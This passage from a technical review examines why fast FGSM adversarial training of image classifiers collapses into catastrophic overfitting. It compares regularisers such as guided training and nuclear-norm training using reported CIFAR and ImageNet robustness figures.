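*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. In this account, the FGSM perturbation carries a faint pattern for each class. The network develops a separate internal route that recognises this pattern, so it classifies the attacked image correctly without learning to resist attacks. This explanation resembles label leaking but adds a claim about where in the network the shortcut lies.

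Their best evidence comes from interventions on a ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255. Penalising patterns shared within a class prevented the collapse and gave 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10), compared with 0.00% without the penalty. Collapsed networks also had a few convolutional weights far from their layer's average, and penalising those outliers prevented the collapse too. One epoch of training on clean images could undo a collapse, but the collapse tended to return.

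One measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits their explanation less well. If perturbations carry a pattern for each class, perturbations for different classes should be easy to tell apart after the collapse. Instead, they overlapped almost completely, whereas those of the healthy network separated by class. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class patterns make up only a small part of the perturbation. That may be right, but their argument then depends mostly on the penalty experiment, and a penalty can prevent a collapse for other reasons.

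### Weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights during the collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. The averaged network's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

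Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the whole path. On paths that ended in a collapsed network, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

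This is a better explanation of why training doesn't recover than of why the collapse begins. Pan proposes resetting the weights to their average when robustness drops, but reports that this fails for plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts too, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias in the drift. If the drift has a consistent direction, something is pushing the weights, so random wandering can't be the full explanation for plain FGSM training, the method in which Pan measured it.

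The 7.5% change in loss may also be larger than it sounds. Pan's protocol uses heavy label smoothing, which trains the network toward only about 60% confidence in the correct class. By a rough calculation, the smoothed loss on ten classes cannot fall below about 1.5, while guessing gives 2.3. If the reported loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change covers about a sixth of the range between them. Even so, the loss changes far less than robustness does, and Pan found that the collapsed end of the path had no lower loss than the other end.

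### Whether "overfitting" is the right word

Several of these findings fit Vivek and Babu's diagnosis. FGSM accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls, which shows that the network specialises in the training attack. PGD training, whose attack is harder to exploit, avoids the collapse. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also connect the collapse to robust overfitting, a more familiar kind of overfitting in which robustness on test images gradually declines while robustness on training images keeps improving. They found that networks in both cases stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. However, this change may be a consequence of the collapse, because ordinary training also makes little use of shared features, and a network whose attack has stopped working is in effect receiving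 ordinary training.

Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, though, and that does not match this failure. Wong and colleagues found that PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM accuracy jumps on test images. The network therefore generalizes to new images but not to new attacks. Vivek and Babu's validation curves could not distinguish overfitting to the images from overfitting to the attack, because their validation examples combined new images with an attack from another network. The curves also show the loss ratio falling as validation loss rises, but not which causes the other.

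Other common remedies for overfitting do poorly here. Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty on the squared size of the weights did not prevent the collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the images makes the loss more linear, but that three standard ways of varying training images (CutMix, Cutout and Mixup) do not. The four-filter network is further evidence that the collapse does not require a network large enough to memorise its data. "Overfitting to the attack" describes these results reasonably well, but it doesn't explain what the network learns or why it learns it so suddenly.

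Dropout may then work for a different reason from the one Vivek and Babu gave. If a collapse depends on one noise-sensitive filter or a narrow path through the network, switching off units at random in every layer would make that filter or path unreliable, and training would be less likely to rely on it. This is speculation, since Vivek and Babu did not measure gradient alignment or look for such filters. If it is right, their networks might still collapse in the second half of the schedule, when dropout is off. They did not collapse in those 50 epochs, presumably partly because the learning rate was lower, but with random-start training a collapse can come much later than epoch 100.

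Nobody seems to have published an independent re-run that could settle this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite dropout scheduling as helping to stabilise FGSM training and group it with other methods of similar robustness, but they do not run it. The 2026 FastAT benchmark, which compares 21 fast methods under AutoAttack, does not include it.

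## Penalties that keep the loss surface smooth

In their other 2020 paper, Vivek and Babu looked for measurable differences between robust and pseudo-robust networks and added terms to the training loss that penalise those differences.

### Two properties of robust networks

They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and another with PGD, and found two properties that only the PGD-trained network had at the end of training.

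First, the average loss on FGSM examples rises steadily with the perturbation size ε in the PGD-trained network, but not in the FGSM-trained network.

Vivek and Babu also compared the logits for the same images attacked with FGSM, iterative FGSM (IFGSM, which takes several small steps from the original image) and R-FGSM (the version from Tramèr and colleagues, which takes a random step first). In the PGD-trained network, the logits for these examples stayed close together throughout training. In the FGSM-trained network, they began close together but moved apart after about 8,000 iterations, when gradient masking began. This separation is to be expected once the loss is no longer close to linear.

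Neither property makes a network robust, since an undefended network can have a steadily rising loss too. The penalties only keep the one-step attack effective, and the network still has to learn robustness from the adversarial examples.

### The three penalties

Each method trains on FGSM examples and adds one penalty, weighted by λ. Below, J is the average classification loss on the FGSM examples and g(x) is the logits for image x.

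- R1: J + λ · ‖g(x_FGSM) − g(x_IFGSM)‖², computed for one image per batch
- R2: J + λ · ‖g(x_FGSM) − g(x_R-FGSM)‖², averaged over the batch
- R3: J_high + λ · max(0, J_low − τ · J_high)

R1 compares the one-step attack directly with a stronger attack, but only for one image in each batch to limit computation. R2 uses only one-step attacks. It resembles GradAlign, but compares the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which avoids the heavy computation of differentiating a gradient.

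In R3, J_low and J_high are the average losses on FGSM examples with a small and a large ε. The penalty is zero only if the loss at the small ε is at most τ times the loss at the large one. On CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu set λ = 1 and τ = 0.6. Applied to the invented one-pixel example from the first section, with 4/255 as the small ε and 8/255 as the large one, this gives:

| | J_low | J_high | Penalty | Total loss |
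|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust solution | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Masked solution | 1.60 | 0.05 | 1.60 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 1.57 | 1.62 |

The penalty reverses the ranking, so the robust solution now has the lower loss.

R3 still gives the robust solution a small penalty because its loss is too flat. If the loss is the same at both sizes, R3 adds 40% of it to the total, even though a robust network should have a low, flat loss. R3 also checks only two points along one direction, so it can miss masking that turns the gradient away from the harmful direction. Either flaw might explain why R3 performs worse than the other two.

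### Accuracy and cost

The results below are for ε = 8/255. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s trained on 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 0.01% | 77.10% | 2.84% |
| R1 | 84.68% | 46.81% | 61.60% | 30.52% |
| R2 | 83.51% | 49.07% | 61.56% | 30.35% |
| R3 | 80.95% | 40.13% | 67.87% | 27.67% |
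| PGD | 86.30% | 47.92% | 68.18% | 33.72% |

Vivek and Babu describe all three penalties as on par with multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, this is fair for R1 and R2, which come within about a point of PGD training in PGD-20 accuracy but lose two or three points of clean accuracy. R3's PGD-20 accuracy is almost eight points lower than PGD training's. On ImageNet, R1 and R2 lose more than six points of clean accuracy and about three under attack, while R3 keeps its clean accuracy but loses six points under attack.

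R3 looks even weaker on MNIST. Its accuracy falls from 86.48% under 40 steps of PGD to 82.88% under 100, compared with 91.18% for a PGD-trained network under the same 100-step attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack needs a perturbation with an average Euclidean length of 2.13 to fool the R3 network, only slightly more than the 1.96 for an FGSM-trained network and well below the 3.69 for a PGD-trained one.

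On CIFAR-10, R3 needs one forward and backward pass to make its adversarial examples, because it uses the sign of the same gradient for both perturbation sizes. PGD training needs seven passes. R2 needs two, one for each attack. R1 needs one for the whole batch and seven more for its single IFGSM image. Vivek and Babu rank R1 as the most computationally demanding, presumably because those seven passes must run one after another, which takes time even for one image.

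They also found a way to improve R3 that takes little compute. On MNIST, using R1 for the first five epochs and R3 for the other fifteen raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 82.88% to 87.52%. Finishing an R3 run with five epochs of R2 gave 87.44%.

### Removing the penalties

All three methods compute extra adversarial examples, which might improve robustness even without a penalty. To test this, Vivek and Babu trained MNIST networks on the same kinds of examples using only the ordinary classification loss. They measured accuracy under 100-step PGD at ε = 0.3.

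| Method | With the penalty | Same kinds of examples, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 88.76% | 0.97% |
| R2 | 90.03% | 33.41% |
| R3 | 82.88% | 0.63% |

The penalties therefore account for most of the robustness. This is especially clear for R1, where one IFGSM image per batch was enough with the penalty, but without it at least 40% of the batch had to be IFGSM examples before robustness improved much.

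Training on R-FGSM examples alone gave 28.76%. This seems to conflict with the result of Wong and colleagues, who reached about 46% on CIFAR-10, a much harder dataset, using random starts and no penalty. The training recipe explains part of the difference. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) credit Wong's success to a suitable step size, early stopping and a cyclic learning rate. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with the older R-FGSM recipe, reached 35.02% under PGD-20.

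Perturbation size probably matters too. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, well above the sizes at which random starts failed on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, because MNIST's high-contrast digits tolerate larger changes than photographs do.

An accuracy of 28.76% is not typical of R-FGSM training, even on MNIST. In 2021, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues reported 82.28% for it under AutoAttack in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, apparently with a deeper network. The ablation shows that R2's penalty was necessary in Vivek and Babu's setup, but it might help much less with a better training recipe.

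### Two workshop papers

R2 was not entirely new, since Vivek, Baburaj and Babu (2019), in *Regularizer to Mitigate Gradient Masking Effect During Single-Step Adversarial Training*, had already penalised the distance between FGSM and R-FGSM logits. Vivek, Revanur and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Pipeline*, followed the idea behind R1 and trained the network to form similar representations of single-step and multi-step adversarial examples. They pipelined the multi-step attack to reduce its computational overhead, and report robustness comparable to multi-step training with computation close to that of single-step training.

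The lab later tested the 2019 penalty with AutoAttack, and the results are the best available indication of how R2 would do. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Sriramanan and colleagues measured 43.72% accuracy, barely above the 43.12% for Wong's random starts. The penalty had a larger lead over random starts in their 2021 comparison on other datasets, with 27.68% to 20.66% on 100 ImageNet classes and 86.21% to 79.02% on MNIST.

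### Guided adversarial training

Guided adversarial training, which Babu's group introduced in 2020, compares the adversarial image with the clean one instead of with a second adversarial image. It therefore needs only one attack per image, where R2 needs two. Its training loss is:

CE(f(x), y) + λ · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the network's class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first term trains the network to classify the clean image correctly, and the second trains it to give the same probabilities after the attack. Keeping the output steady around each image also keeps the loss smooth, so a single gradient step remains a good attack.

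The attack uses the same two terms. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Move every pixel up or down at random by ε/2.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the squared distance from the clean image's probabilities.
3. Take one step of size ε in the direction of that gradient's sign, and move any pixel that passes the limit back to it.

In the second step, the distance term weights each class's gradient by how far that class's probability has already moved. If the random noise has raised "dog" by 0.10 and "deer" by 0.01, the gradient for "dog" gets ten times the weight. This guides the step towards a class that the image is already approaching, which matters more in a one-step attack than in one that can change direction later. Without the noise, no probability would have moved and the distance term's gradient would be zero. The attack omits this term in alternate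 iterations to vary the training examples.

Sriramanan and colleagues measured 47.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for guided training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.57% for PGD training and 48.75% for TRADES. In the group's 2021 paper, PGD training reached 48.75% with the same architecture, probably because they had adopted early stopping, and guided training fell behind it.

### Nuclear-norm training

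In that 2021 paper, Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the guided penalty is too strict because it restrains changes in every output equally. Their replacement, nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), considers the whole batch at once. It forms a matrix D with one row per image and one column per class, in which each entry is the change in a logit caused by the attack. The training loss is then:

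CE(f(X), Y) + λ · ‖D‖∗

In this formula f gives logits, X and Y are the batch's images and labels, and ‖D‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is small when the attack changes all the images' logits in similar ways. Consider two images and two classes, with invented numbers:

| Changes in the logits | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) for both images | 8 | 2.83 |
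| (2, 0) for one image, (0, 2) for the other | 8 | 4 |

A penalty on squared distances treats the two cases alike. The nuclear norm is larger in the second, where the changes point in different directions. NuAT therefore lets the outputs move along a few shared directions and restrains the rest. (Pan describes the term as penalising concentration in a few directions, which is the reverse of what this arithmetic gives.)

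The attack maximises the same quantity, which pushes the images in a batch towards a wider variety of wrong classes. It is less clear whether the shared directions are the ones a classifier needs, and the main support for the idea is how well the method performs. In the group's tests, NuAT reached 49.24% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about two points more than guided training. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 31.96%, compared with 28.92% for guided training.

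Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that NuAT can become unstable in large networks and long training runs. One of their variants switches to a two-step attack when the loss on clean images drops suddenly, which is a warning sign of instability.

### An outside comparison

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented 21 training methods, including guided training and NuAT but not R1, R2 or R3. They trained each for 100 epochs with three random seeds, using the same ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. The comparison is independent of Babu's lab, although Pan and Yao helped develop four of the competing methods. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack.

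| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes to train on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| Guided | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% | 48 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

On CIFAR-10 the benchmark largely confirms the lab's results. NuAT comes within half a point of the PGD-trained network in less than half the time, and its score is close to the 50.75% that the lab reported with averaged weights. (PGD training without averaging reached only 44.33%, but the other methods in the table also use averaging, so that is the wrong comparison.)

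The results do not hold on the harder datasets. NuAT scores below plain FGSM training on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and guided training does so on Tiny-ImageNet. The two methods seem to fail in different ways. Guided training gives nearly the same result in every run and has high clean accuracy, 65.52% on CIFAR-100 against 57.62% for PGD training with averaged weights, which suggests that its penalty is too weak for the dataset. This is possibly because probabilities spread over 100 classes change less under attack than probabilities over ten, which shrinks the squared distance.

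NuAT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Its average accuracy falls from 25.37% under PGD-10 to 21.63% under 50 steps and 14.41% under AutoAttack, which suggests that some of the networks had masked gradients.

The benchmark's choice of checkpoints makes stability hard to judge. From each run, Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a network that collapses late in training can still get a good score from an earlier epoch. When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the same protocol, it collapsed around epoch 20 with all three seeds, yet its benchmark score is 37.28%. Pan also counted 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's released training curves. Keeping the best checkpoint is reasonable for a developer who can run the checks, but the resulting score doesn't show how the run ended.

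Selecting by PGD-10 accuracy can also fail in the opposite direction, by not rejecting a collapsed network. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59% until the end of training, while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to about 26%.

### A smaller nuclear-norm weight

Pan traced NuAT's failure on harder datasets to the size of its penalty. Pan's training loss combines the nuclear norm with a second penalty, the squared distance between clean and adversarial logits. This second penalty is similar to the guided penalty but uses logits instead of probabilities. With a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0, which works on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

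Lowering the penalty weight removed the problem. On CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 1.25 gave 27.15% over four seeds, slightly above the 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights, and took roughly half the computation. A single run at 2.0 gave 25.45%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a penalty weight of 1.0 gave 20.47%, against 19.77% for PGD training. Pan's reset to the averaged weights never triggered in these runs, so it cannot explain the improvement. The reset mattered on CIFAR-10, where half of the runs without it collapsed.

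The lead on CIFAR-100 is only a quarter of a point and may partly reflect extra tuning, since Pan found the weights by trying a range of settings for each dataset. The nuclear norm's contribution also looks modest there. Three CIFAR-100 runs without it scored between 24.93% and 26.36%, so the second penalty supplies most of the robustness. Pan does not report a run with a small nuclear-norm weight and no second penalty, which would be the most direct test of whether NuAT itself needs only a lower weight.
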